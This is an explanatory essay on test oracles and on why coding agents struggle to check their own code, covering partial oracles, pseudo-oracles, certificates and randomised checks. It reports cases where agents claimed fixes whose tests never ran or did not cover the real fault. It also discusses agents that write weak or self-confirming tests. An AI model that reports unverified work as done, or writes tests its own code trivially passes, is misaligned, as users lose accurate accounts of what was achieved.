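# Why a language model cannot easily check its own code

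## What it takes to decide that a programming task is done

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a computer program from a person's description in ordinary language. Someone or something then has to decide whether the code does what the person asked for. Programmers have always had to do this for their own and each other's work, usually by running the program on a few inputs and looking at the output. When a model writes the code, it can also be asked to check it, and several companies sell products that work this way. How well these products can work depends on what a check has to contain, which is easiest to see in a very small program.

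Suppose a payment app needs a function (a small, self-contained piece of a program) that takes a bill's total in cents and the number of people, and returns each person's share in whole cents. The programmer's instruction is to "split the bill evenly". But if three friends share a bill of 10 dollars, shares of 333 cents leave one cent over.

The instruction is a *specification*, a statement in prose or in logic of what a program must do. A *test* is an input, or a sequence of actions, together with a judgement of whether the program's response is right. Here the input, 1,000 cents and three people, is easy to supply, but the judgement is harder. The source of that judgement is the *test oracle*, which can be a known answer, a rule, another program, or a person looking at the screen. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle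 as a function that takes a record of what someone did to a program and how the program responded, and returns true or false, though it may return nothing for some records.

Several tests together make a *test suite*. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) represents a suite as a finite set of pairs (x, o), where x is an input or a series of interactions and o is an oracle. Most programs accept far more inputs than anyone can try, so a suite covers only some of them. *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering, accordingly defines testing as covering a finite set of cases from a domain that is usually infinite. A *verifier* is an executable check that returns PASS or FAIL for a proposed solution to a whole task. It may run a test suite, and it may also inspect the records in a database or the commands that an agent issued.

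### The loop of a coding agent

A *coding agent* is a language model that repeatedly edits files and runs commands until it declares a programming task done. The model only produces text. Ordinary software called the harness carries out the commands in that text and returns their output to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, such as a command line. If the reply contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the text so far and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message to the user instead.

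To build the bill splitter, the model might request the app's existing files, write the function, and write a test that expects `[334, 333, 333]` for 1,000 cents and three people. The test fails because the function returns three shares of 333. The model changes the code to add the spare cent to the first share and runs the test again. The test passes, and the model reports that the bill splitter is ready. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives much the same sequence for the request "fix the failing tests": run the suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the suite again.

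The bare loop ends when the agent sends the user any message, whether or not the code is right. In Bolin's example, the agent adds an architecture diagram to a project's README at the user's request and reports that it is done, but the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed.

Anthropic's *Best practices* also warns that "Claude stops when the work looks done" and that, without a check to run, the user has to catch every mistake. The guide recommends giving the agent a check that returns a pass or a fail, such as a test suite, the exit code that shows whether a build succeeded, a linter (a program that flags suspicious constructions), or a screenshot to compare with a design. A user can also have the harness run the check as a script and block the turn from ending until it passes, although Claude Code ends the turn anyway after eight consecutive blocks. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*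 says that with explicit criteria, such as a number of tests passed, the model doesn't have to decide what is "good enough".

This is sound advice, and it makes getting a good check the hard part. If the user already has one, the agent can work unattended until its code passes. If the agent has to write the check too, as in the session above, the decision that the task is done still depends on the model's reading of the request. In that session the model assumed that the first person takes the odd cent, wrote the test on that assumption, and then made the function pass it.

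### Running, passing and doing what someone wanted

When programmers call a task "done", they often don't distinguish between code that runs, code that passes its tests, and code that does what the user wanted. For example, a user might want a function that splits a bill of 1000 as evenly as possible among three friends. A function that returns `[1000, 0, 0]` runs and passes any test that only checks the sum of the shares, but it doesn't split the bill evenly.

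Failures occur at each step, and Gao (2026) traces some real ones in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*. Gao had two fairly small models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2, fix known bugs in public software projects. In one task on Django, a framework for building websites in Python, an agent's edit used a name that the file had never imported. The edit was in a function that the test runner calls while starting up, so neither of the two requested tests began. The agent still claimed to have fixed the bug. Gao records such a result as UNKNOWN, because tests that never ran give no evidence for or against the fix. When Gao substituted the original function during startup only, so that the tests could begin, both failed.

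A second Django task went wrong at a later stage. Programs often hold output back and send it in batches, and a "flush" immediately sends whatever is waiting. Django had a wrapper around its output stream, and calling flush on the wrapper did nothing. Qwen's repair added a flush to every write, but calling flush directly still did nothing. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text, and then checked whether a flush had reached the underlying stream at any point. The writes had triggered one, so the test passed. Gao then cleared the record of flushes after a write and called flush by itself, and no flush reached the stream. The repair also crashed on output objects that can write but have no flush, which had worked before.

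Devstral's repair of the same fault did forward the explicit flush, and it also passed the official test, so no one could have told the working repair from the defective one by that result. Gao draws no rate from these single incidents, but they show that code can pass a properly run test from the project's own maintainers and still not do what was requested.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, gave real software issues to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 38% of its submissions, give or take 19 percentage points, passed the test cases written by the projects' maintainers. METR reviewed a subset of the submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could have merged without changes. Later models are much stronger, so the 38% figure is out of date. But the tests did not cover everything the maintainers wanted, and a stronger model does not by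 itself make the tests more complete.

Sion and April complicate the third question by separating the requirement, which is what people need, from the specification, which is what somebody wrote down. A program can meet the specification without meeting the requirement. For example, "Split the bill evenly" doesn't specify who should pay a leftover cent, and testing a program against that instruction can't show who that should be.

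### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A *false acceptance* occurs when a check passes a solution that does not meet the task, and a *false rejection* occurs when it fails a solution that does. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls these a "miss" and a "false alarm", and gives an example of each from the tester Doug Hoffman. A program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 after ten hours will pass a test that checks only the sum. A test that requires a printer to produce a page within a minute will fail a working printer that is still finishing someone else's long document.

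Barr and colleagues put the two requirements into logical form. Let G be an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and D the oracle that a tester actually has. D never wrongly accepts a behaviour if D(a) ⇒ G(a) for every behaviour a, and never wrongly rejects one if G(a) ⇒ D(a) for every a. Either condition is trivial to meet alone, since a check that always returns FAIL satisfies the first and one that always returns PASS satisfies the second. Meeting both is hard, and Barr and colleagues note that oracles cannot do so in general.

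A programmer could check bill-splitting code in three ways. The first compares the output with one expected answer, the second only tests whether the shares add up to the bill, and the third also requires that no two shares differ by more than one cent.

| Proposed shares | Exactly `[334, 333, 333]` | Sum is 1,000 | Sum is 1,000 and shares differ by at most one cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[334, 333, 333]` | PASS | PASS | PASS |
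| `[333, 334, 333]` | FAIL | PASS | PASS |
| `[1000, 0, 0]` | FAIL | PASS | FAIL |
| `[333, 333, 333]` | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |

If any fair split will do, the first check is too strict, because it rejects `[333, 334, 333]`, which is as even as the expected answer. The second check is far too loose. It accepts all 501,501 ways to divide 1,000 cents into three shares of zero or more whole cents, though only three are fair. It is still useful because it catches the lost cent in `[333, 333, 333]`. Such a check is a *partial oracle*, which means it can detect some wrong outputs without having the right one to compare them with. The third check accepts the three fair splits and nothing else.

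The third check ignores who paid the restaurant, which may matter. If the app's owner wants the payer to absorb the odd cent, only one of the three fair splits is correct, and the third check accepts two wrong ones. If the payer is also first in the list, the "too strict" check is exactly right for this bill. The code is the same in each case, but which check is right depends on who should absorb the odd cent, and the specification doesn't say.

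Products differ in how they assign the penny left over when a bill doesn't divide evenly. Monese assigns any excess to the person splitting the bill, according to its help page *What happens if the amount I want to split is an odd number?* The expense-sharing app Tricount warns that when three people split 100 dollars, one will owe 33.34 and the others 33.33. Splitwise, a similar app, used to hand out spare pennies at random. One user retyped the same figures, got different amounts, and reported this as a fault in *splitting expense by shares calculation isn't accurate*. The company replied that the method would in theory be fair over time, and promised a more consistent one. In *Uneven splits in shared tabs*, a user of the bank Monzo's forum complained that the odd penny always favoured the same partner and asked for it to alternate.

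Each of these rules needs a different test. If the odd cent is assigned at random, with equal chances, a test that requires `[334, 333, 333]` will fail a correct program two times out of three. If it alternates, the right answer depends on who paid extra last time, so a test that calls the function only once is not enough. If it goes to the payer, the test must specify who the payer is, and anyone writing it properly will find that the function lacks that input, because as first described it receives only a total and a number of people.

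### The argument in its careful form

Writing a good check therefore raises the same questions as writing the function: whether the shares must add up exactly, how far they may differ, and who takes the remainder. Whoever writes the function can answer some of these by accident. Someone who adds the remainder to the first share because that is the shortest code has chosen a rule without thinking about it, and the rule may well be acceptable. Whoever writes the check can't answer them this way, because the check must also return a result for the other arrangements.

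*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference in general terms. A solver needs only one valid solution, but a verifier must accept all the valid ones and reject the rest, so its author has to separate what the task requires from what it leaves free. In *Veritas* (2026), a system that has agents write verifiers, the agent must ask before writing each condition whether a correct solution "written in a different but equivalent way" would pass, and must relax or remove the condition if not. This is a good rule, but applying it to `[333, 334, 333]` requires knowing whether that split is equivalent, and the specification left that out.

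A check that accepts all correct code and rejects all incorrect code often requires much of the knowledge needed to solve the task. A model that lacks some of that knowledge when it writes the code will probably also lack it when it writes the check.

Writing a check requires much of what writing the solution requires, but not all of it. The third check for the bill adds and compares but never divides, so its author doesn't need the solution's arithmetic but still has to decide what happens to the odd cent. When the rules are settled and the work is in finding an answer that obeys them, checking may take very little work. A sudoku is the usual example. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* contrasts it with certain data-processing programs, where confirming that someone else's code works takes as long as writing one's own. Wei also observes that good test cases make any proposed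 program quick to check, though someone must first prepare them.

The claim applies to many programming tasks, but certainly not to all. Even dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify may be too crude. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* likens it to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Whether the claim holds for a given task depends largely on how much of the right answer someone already has before checking begins.

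## Where the expected answer comes from

Since the 1970s, software testers have called the person or thing that holds the right answer a "test oracle". Barr and colleagues trace the term to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In a 1981 survey quoted by the tester Michael Bolton on his site DevelopSense, Howden wrote that testing needs an external mechanism for checking the output, such as a table, values worked out by hand, simulated results, or an informal description of the requirements. For example, someone testing a tax program can check its output against the tax office's published table.

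The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker argued in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) that testers often lack an oracle, a way to tell whether a program's output is right. Most testing researchers studied how to choose good inputs and assumed that someone could then tell whether the outputs were right, which Weyuker called the oracle assumption. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by Kaner, she wrote that it is unusual for an oracle "to be pragmatically attainable or even to exist". Weyuker calls a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if a tester would need an extraordinary amount of time to work out whether its output is right. People can still learn something from running such a program, but they can't compare its output with a known answer.

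### Four sources of a judgement

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the judgement comes from. The last column applies each category to the bill splitter.

| Category | Source of the judgement | Publications | For the bill splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal specification, such as a set of equations or a contract in the code | 317 | A written rule that the shares sum to the bill and differ by at most one cent |
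| Derived | Documentation, past runs, an earlier version or another program | 245 | The shares that last year's version of the app returned |
| Implicit | Knowledge that applies to nearly every program | 76 | The function must not crash |
| No automated oracle | A person | 56 | A friend who looks at the shares and says whether they are fair |

Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function that takes what someone did to a program and how the program responded, and returns a verdict. This definition covers all four. In symbols, the oracle is D: TA ⇀ {true, false}, where TA is the set of all sequences of stimuli and responses, and the half-arrow means that some sequences may get no verdict. A stimulus can be an input, a setting or the contents of a database, and a response can be an output or the time the program took. They also define a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between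 0 and 1 for cases where a tester can only say how likely the behaviour is to be acceptable.

One example is a program that squares its input. The condition o = i², where i is the input and o is the output, gives the right answer for infinitely many inputs, which no table could do. But writing that condition is almost the same as writing the program.

Specified oracles have the most publications, but they need a formal specification, which most projects lack. Derived oracles use what a project already has. An earlier version of a program is a good oracle for behaviour that should stay the same, so it suits repairs and refactoring. It can't check a new feature, and if the requirements have changed, it will mark the new, correct behaviour as wrong. A person can judge nearly anything, but slowly, and the effort depends on the test. Barr and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged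 a program's outputs faster and more accurately when the generated text inputs read more like real language.

Implicit oracles are the easiest to use, because they require no knowledge of what the program is for. A test that calls the bill splitter and ignores the result will still fail if the function crashes. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, found that coding agents wrote many tests of roughly this sort. They searched 86,156 sets of changes to test files, which five agents had submitted to public software projects between December 2024 and July 2025, for added commands that check a result. In 80.2% they found either no such command or only a weak one, such as a check that the function returned something. Only 11.3% were classed as comparing a value with an expected one, and another 5.7% as combining several strong kinds of check.

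The 80.2% probably makes these tests look worse than they were. An agent that adds three lines to an existing test file may be relying on comparisons already there, which the search would miss. Files that the agents created from scratch are better evidence, and the share of those with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Agents have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so even these rates are weak evidence about current ones. Banik and colleagues also point out that an equality check may test the wrong property, and Sion and April note that a model-generated judgement can be wrong.

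### Unknown answers, too much output, and misunderstandings

Weyuker describes three classes of non-testable program. One class consists of programs that people write to find an answer they don't have. Barr and colleagues quote Weyuker's remark that there would be "no need to write such programs, if the correct answer were known". For example, an engineer might write a program to calculate how a new bridge will sway in a storm because nobody has the figure.

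Other programs produce more output than anyone has time to check. If a payroll program covers 40,000 employees and a clerk needs five minutes to work out one payslip by hand, working out all of them would take more than 3,300 hours, and the next payroll is due in a month. Someone could find the right answer for every line, so the only difficulty is the amount of work. In practice, people check a few payslips carefully and skim the rest.

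In the remaining class, the tester has misunderstood the task and so compares the output with the wrong specification. An engineer who doesn't know the answer, or a clerk with 40,000 payslips, knows that something is missing and can look for a partial check or treat the result with caution. But a tester who has misread the task believes that an oracle exists, because they can compare the output with an expected answer and get a clear result.

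A test based on a misreading of the task can pass wrong code if the programmer misread the task in the same way. It can also fail correct code, which someone may then change to match the test. Suppose the owner of the payment app wants the person who paid the restaurant to absorb the odd cent. Ana, Ben and Carla share a bill of 1,000 cents that Carla paid, and the existing code correctly returns `[333, 333, 334]`. A tester who assumes that the first person on the list takes the odd cent expects `[334, 333, 333]`, sees a failure and changes the code until the test passes. The code is now wrong, and anyone who later restores the right behaviour will see a failing test.

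Writing more tests doesn't help here, since each new expected answer comes from the same misreading. Having a second person read the request might help, or asking the owner a question. Calling such a program non-testable is a little odd, because a tester who understood the request could easily test it. The class still matters for a coding agent that writes both the function and its tests, since one misreading can then enter both. Researchers have since measured how often this happens.

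### Recognising a wrong answer without the right one

A tester who doesn't know the right answer can often still reject a wrong one. In Weyuker's example, a program that computes the total assets of a large company prints $300. The tester can see that this is wrong without knowing the true total. A check like this is a partial oracle, as is the check in the bill splitter that only adds up the shares.

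Such a check catches more errors when the tester can guess the answer more precisely. Suppose the company has assets of $1.2 billion. A program that stops after the first line of the accounts will probably print something absurd. A program that leaves out one warehouse worth $4 million will print $1.196 billion, which looks just as reasonable as the correct total. The check always accepts the correct total, along with a very large number of wrong ones.

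Knowledge of the subject can narrow the range. Weyuker's other example is a program that computes sines, run on 42°. Many people remember from school that sin 30° is 0.5 and sin 45° is about 0.7071. The sine rises steadily from 0° to 90°, so sin 42° must lie between those two values. The curve also bends downwards over this stretch, which means that a straight line drawn between the points at 30° and 45° runs below it. At 42° the line has covered 12 of the 15 degrees, so its height there is

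0.5 + (12/15) × (0.7071 − 0.5) ≈ 0.6657.

The right answer therefore lies between 0.6657 and 0.7071. Here is how both ranges treat a correct program and four faulty ones.

| Program | Output for 42° | Between 0.5 and 0.7071 | Between 0.6657 and 0.7071 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6691 | PASS | PASS |
| Reads 42 as radians | −0.9165 | FAIL | FAIL |
| Computes the cosine | 0.7431 | FAIL | FAIL |
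| Reads 42 as gradians (400 to a circle) | 0.6129 | PASS | FAIL |
| Uses the series x − x³/6 and stops there | 0.6674 | PASS | PASS |

The narrower range catches the confusion of units that the wider one missed. The last program approximates the sine with the first two terms of an infinite series, and its error of 0.0017 is too small for either range to detect. A tester who knows some calculus can lower the upper limit to 0.6701, because the curve also lies below its tangent at 45°, but the shortened series still passes. Each tighter range takes more mathematics, and a tester who keeps going long enough will have computed the sine by another method. Metamorphic testing can catch some of the remaining errors by checking relations between several outputs of one program.

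### Writing the program twice

Davis and Weyuker proposed the *pseudo-oracle* as another way to deal with the missing answer. It is a second program, written separately to the same specification, and a tester compares its output with the first program's. Barr and colleagues write the condition for acceptance as f₁ ≠ f₂ ∧ o₁ = o₂, meaning that two different programs receive the same input x and return equal outputs. The method works for the bridge because neither programmer has to know the answer beforehand, and for the payroll because a computer can compare all 40,000 payslips. It can also expose a misunderstanding, provided the second programmer works from the original request and not from the first programmer's account of it.

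This takes a lot of work, though. Weyuker notes that a single result requires two programs, and a third if a computer is to compare their outputs. Someone also has to decide which differences the third program should count as disagreements. For example, if one payroll program rounds each deduction and the other rounds only the total, many payslips will differ by a cent.

*A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) reviewed 137 papers on testing without an oracle, many of them about reducing the work of producing the second program. This program can be slow because nobody will use it in production, and Davis and Weyuker suggested writing it in a language that favours quick development. Testers can also use an older version or a rival product, or search public code collections for something that does the same job. Adapting code from these collections often takes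 more work than it seems to, because the code may depend on other parts of its original project and take its input in a different format. When the requirements change, someone must update both programs.

A disagreement between the two programs also doesn't show which is wrong, so a programmer may have to debug both. With three or more versions, a tester can accept the majority's output, but Patel and Hierons note that the majority can disagree with a correct program. If both programs make the same mistake on the same input, their outputs match and the comparison misses it. This is more likely when one team writes both, though separate teams also make some of the same mistakes.

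A coding agent can write a second payroll program in far less time than a team would have needed in 1982, so the expense that worried Weyuker matters much less now. An independent second program is harder to get, because the same model reading the same request may well make the same assumptions.

### Trying it on something simple

Testers can also run the program on inputs so simple that they know the answer, then trust it on other inputs. The engineer can try the bridge with no wind, and the clerk can try one employee on a fixed salary with no overtime. Weyuker warns that this trust is often misplaced, because programs tend to go wrong on the complicated cases. A programmer has usually gone through the simple case while writing the code, and a simple input may run only a small part of it. A bill of 900 cents split among three people gives 300 each under every rule for the odd cent, so this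 test can't show whether the code follows the right rule.

The sine program that stops after two terms shows the same pattern. It returns exactly 0 at 0° and 0.4997 at 30°, which is correct to three decimal places. But at 90° it returns 0.9248, where the answer is 1. The tester knows the right answer at 90° just as well as at 30°, so inputs like 90°, which have a familiar answer and still expose the error, are worth looking for.

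### Three requests to a coding agent

People now ask coding agents for programs in all three of Weyuker's classes. A scientist who asks for a simulation usually wants an answer that nobody has. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, imagines a researcher who asks a model to write a program that calculates the heat stress in a reactor part. The program runs and draws smooth temperature fields, but its time steps are too long for the method and the stresses are wrong by a factor of three. Nobody notices until weeks later, when a colleague runs a separate simulation as a pseudo-oracle. Yang, who works for a company in this field, reports that 42% of generated simulations failed silently, and that adding a checking agent cut this to 1.5% over 134 test cases.

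*Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (2026) gives the example of a particle simulation that finishes normally but violates conservation of momentum. It argues that none of the usual kinds of oracle deals directly with such errors. That seems too strong, at least for this example, because comparing the total momentum before and after is a good partial oracle. Kaner lists physical laws among the oracles that a tester can program.

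Some simulations also have a simple case with a known answer. *ASCEND* (2026), a system in which agents run scientific programs on large computers, uses the spread of heat across a flat plate. It starts from a temperature pattern that keeps its shape as it fades, and an exact formula describes the result. The developers tested the check by planting ten defects in the program, and at first it caught six. Three of the misses came from faults in the tool that planted the defects. In the fourth, the program had switched to less precise arithmetic, and the check had loosened its tolerance to match the precision of the output, so part of its expected answer came from the program under test. Once the developers set the required precision in advance, the check caught all ten defects and passed three harmless changes.

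*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models writing programs for structural and similar calculations, concludes that the expected results should be justified independently of the agent that writes the code. In one run, a separate testing agent found failures that the coding agent had missed. The testing agent kept its tests when they disagreed with the code, and the coding agent then corrected the numerical errors one after another.

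Sometimes an independent program already runs the same simulation, so the expected answer is mostly known. In Anthropic's *long running Claude*, a researcher has an agent write a new version of a program that cosmologists use to predict statistical properties of the early universe's radiation. Other programs for this calculation already existed, so the agent had a pseudo-oracle from the start. The post recommends agents for work of this kind, such as rewriting old Fortran code or debugging against a reference program.

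A data migration, like the payroll, produces too much output for a person to check in full. Suppose an agent moves two million customer records from an old database to a new one. Anyone can check a single record by comparing the old and new versions. But if the agent's program has damaged 200 of them, a random sample of 500 will miss every damaged record about 95% of the time. A computer can compare all two million, but only if someone first writes down how each old field should appear in the new database, which amounts to writing much of the migration again. Simpler checks, such as counting the records or adding up the balances, would miss an error that swapped two customers' balances.

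The agent could also convert the new records back and compare them with the originals, which Kaner calls an inverse oracle. This catches lost data but can miss a misread date format. Suppose the old database stores 3 April 2025 as 03/04/2025, and the agent reads it as 4 March. If the agent makes the same assumption when converting back, every record matches its original and the check passes. The date conversion then belongs to the class of misunderstood tasks.

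If no one has computed a report before, its correct answer is unknown, even if the report fits on one page. Suppose a manager asks which regions cost the company more to serve than they bring in. The accounts department already has the total revenue, so an analyst can check that the regional revenues add up to it. The analyst can also work out one small region by hand, or write a second query and compare the results. But the manager hasn't said what "cost to serve" includes. If the agent counts deliveries and leaves out support calls, it can invent three customers, calculate their costs the same way and write tests that its own program passes, and the revenues will still add up. Nobody has last year's figure for comparison, so the manager may well close a region because of the report.

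## When checking is easier than solving, and when it is not

The manager's report is hard to check because nobody knows what the figures should be. For some programs, though, a person can check the output without already knowing the answer, and checking it takes far less work than finding it. If most code were like this, a model could check its own work with little effort, and it would matter much less that a good check can require much of the knowledge needed to write the program.

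A person can check a finished sudoku grid by confirming that each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once, which takes 27 short steps, and then comparing the grid with the printed clues. Solving a puzzle with 51 empty cells means finding one arrangement among 9⁵¹, or about 4.6 × 10⁴⁸, though good methods quickly rule out most of them.

Factoring shows a larger gap. It takes a while to discover by hand that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but one multiplication confirms it. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, even though checking an answer takes a split second.

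A check on a sorting program must confirm that the output is in order and that it contains the same elements as the input. A check for order alone would accept `[1, 1, 1]` as the sorted form of `[3, 1, 2]`. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, point out that checking the order takes one pass through the list, but that the most efficient way to compare the elements is to sort both lists, which is the original task again. They also describe two ways to avoid this. If the program moves elements only by swapping pairs, and the few lines that do the swapping are correct, it can't lose or add an element. Alternatively, a checker can give each value a random label below some large prime p, add up the labels in each list, and compare the remainders after division by p. If the lists hold different elements, the remainders match with a probability of about 1/p.

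Whoever writes either check must know what "sorted" means but doesn't need to know how to sort. This works because the specification of sorting is complete, short and undisputed.

### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two square matrices A and B, each with n rows, computes each entry of the product from one row of A and one column of B, which takes n multiplications. The product has n² entries, so the method takes n³ multiplications in total, or a billion when n is 1,000. Strassen's method is faster, at about n^2.81 steps according to lecture slides from the National University of Singapore, and the best known method takes roughly n^2.37 according to *Freivalds’ Algorithm* (2024).

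The computer scientist Rusins Freivalds found a way to check a proposed product C in about n² steps, which *Freivalds’ Algorithm* traces to a 1977 paper. The University of Washington's *lecture 13* gives it in this form:

1. Choose a column r of n entries, each 0 or 1 at random.
2. Compute Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr.
3. Accept C if A(Br) = Cr.

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes n² multiplications. The check does this three times, so it needs 3 million multiplications for n = 1,000.

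For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a faulty program returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r is (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the check rejects C. If r is (1, 0), then A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the check accepts C even though it is wrong.

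The chance of such a false acceptance is at most 1/2 for any wrong C. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some non-zero entry d in row i and column j. The check can accept only if row i of D, multiplied by r, gives zero:

d · rⱼ + (the sum of the other terms in the row) = 0.

Once the other entries of r are fixed, only one value of rⱼ solves the equation. Since rⱼ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, it takes that value at most half the time. Raskhodnikova (2022) notes in *Randomness in Computing* that k independent repetitions reduce the probability of error to at most 2⁻ᵏ.

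*Freivalds’ Algorithm* describes a variant that does better in one trial. It picks a random number r below a prime p > n² and uses the column 1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹, doing all arithmetic modulo p. Each nonzero row of D then becomes a polynomial in r with at most n − 1 roots, so a wrong product passes with probability below 1/n.

| Method | Multiplications for n = 1,000 | Chance of accepting a wrong product |
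|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook product, then compare | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |
| One trial with zeros and ones | 3,000,000 | At most 1/2 |
| Twenty trials with zeros and ones | 60,000,000 | At most 1 in 1,048,576 |
| One trial with powers of r | About 3,000,000 | Less than 1 in 1,000 |

The saving depends on chance. According to Raskhodnikova, the fastest known check without random numbers takes as long as multiplying the matrices.

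This check is close to ideal for a coding agent that writes a matrix program. It never rejects a correct product of whole numbers, works on any input, and needs no expected answer. With decimals, rounding makes the two sides differ slightly, so someone must choose a tolerance. But the table counts the computer's steps, not what someone must know to write the check. A check that runs a hundred times faster than the program can still take just as much understanding of the task to write.

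### Certificates

A finished sudoku grid contains all the evidence needed to check it. Other answers need extra evidence, which computer scientists call a *certificate* or witness. Certificates are central to the best-known theory of easy checking.

In complexity theory, a program counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a fast program can check. "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is such a question, and 83 is a certificate. The class P contains the questions that a fast program can answer without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If so, some questions have certificates that a fast program can check, but no fast program can answer those questions without one.

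A question belongs to NP only if its certificates are easy to check, so the theory compares checking with solving only among problems already chosen for easy checking. John Wentworth, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, raises this as an objection to the conclusion that checking is easier than solving in general. The objection is fair and applies strongly to code. NP also requires an exact rule for what counts as a valid certificate, which "split the bill evenly" doesn't supply.

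It is often harder to certify that a problem has no solution than to certify that it has one. Cook asks how anyone who has found no solution can know that they looked hard enough. But some problems have a simple certificate for either answer. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table. A seating plan certifies that this is possible. If it is impossible, the host can point to a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the ring must alternate between the tables, but because their number is odd, the last would share a table with the first, and those two have also quarrelled. McConnell and colleagues use this problem, stated in terms of graphs, to introduce programs that return a certificate with every answer.

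A certificate can even prove a claim about every possible alternative. The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Division confirms that 18 divides both numbers, but not that no larger number does. An extended version of Euclid's method also returns the numbers 4 and −5, which satisfy 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must therefore divide 18, so it can't be larger than 18.

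Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who co-wrote *Certifying Algorithms*, came to this approach through a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. A program added to it in 1991 used a method well known to be correct to decide whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They took some days to find the mistake. The program had returned a drawing with each "yes" but nothing with a "no", so users had to trust the "no". When the repaired program answers "no", it also returns a part of the network that can't be drawn without a crossing.

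A user can ask a coding agent for a program that gives a certificate with each answer, which a short separate checker can use to judge the answer. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 algorithms of this kind in 2010. These algorithms solve well-defined problems such as finding the shortest route, but nobody has a certificate to prove that a figure is what it costs to serve the northern region.

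Silvio Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows much more generally that, under certain assumptions, every computation has a short certificate of correctness, meaning that the computer followed the given program faithfully. The program itself can still be wrong, so a bill splitter that returns `[1000, 0, 0]` could have a valid certificate.

### When a checker is already a solver

Suppose a shop needs a function that returns "yes" if a customer qualifies for a refund and "no" otherwise. Someone has a checker that takes the customer's details and a proposed answer, with no certificate, and always gives the right verdict. Then the shop no longer needs the function:

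`def qualifies(customer): return check(customer, "yes")`

The checker accepts "yes" exactly when the customer qualifies, so one call to it gives the same result as the function. The checker therefore can't be substantially easier to write, or faster to run, than the function.

The central argument holds exactly here, and much business software consists of such rules. But its conclusion is about a checker that works for every customer. A tester can write down that a customer who returned an unused lamp after nine days should get a refund, and this requires knowing the answer to that case, not the whole policy. Code that passes ten such tests can still be wrong about every other customer.

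A program can use a checker to find an answer when there are only a few possibilities. If a parcel falls into exactly one of five price bands, the program can find the right band by checking at most four of them. Longer answers can leave too many possibilities to try. There are about 9 × 10⁹⁹⁹ numbers with 1,000 digits, so a checker for factors of that length is of little help in finding one, and solving can remain much harder than checking. But checking a long answer isn't always easier than finding it. Wei mentions adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum often takes as much work as the addition.

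Whether a check repeats the work can also depend on how soon it must report a mistake. A priority queue stores jobs and hands out the most urgent one on request. A checker that must catch every mistake immediately has to track which waiting job is the most urgent, and McConnell and colleagues show that it must essentially be a priority queue itself. A checker that may report mistakes later has much less to do. When the queue hands out a job with urgency 7, the checker records that no job still waiting should be more urgent than 7, and tests each of those jobs against that limit when it leaves. On average, this adds only a small, fixed amount of work per operation. But a hospital using the queue might learn of a mistake only after the wrong patient has gone in.

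Checking never has to be harder than solving if the checker's author may choose what counts as a proof. As one reply to Wentworth points out, the proof can be blank and the checker can solve the problem from scratch. *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) describes a similar "trivial checker", which runs a correct program and compares the answers, but excludes it by requiring a useful checker to be much faster than any program for the problem. The reply is correct but is of little use to a coding agent, because the agent can build this checker only if it already has a correct program, which it could submit instead.

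### Running the program on other inputs

In the refund argument, the checker receives only the input and the answer. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, who began a theory of program checking in 1989, also let the checker run the program under test on other inputs.

Kompella and Adleman quote Blum's definition of a checker, which receives a program P, an input x and a confidence setting k. With a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ, the checker must return CORRECT if P is right on all inputs and BUGGY if P is wrong on x. If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may return either verdict.

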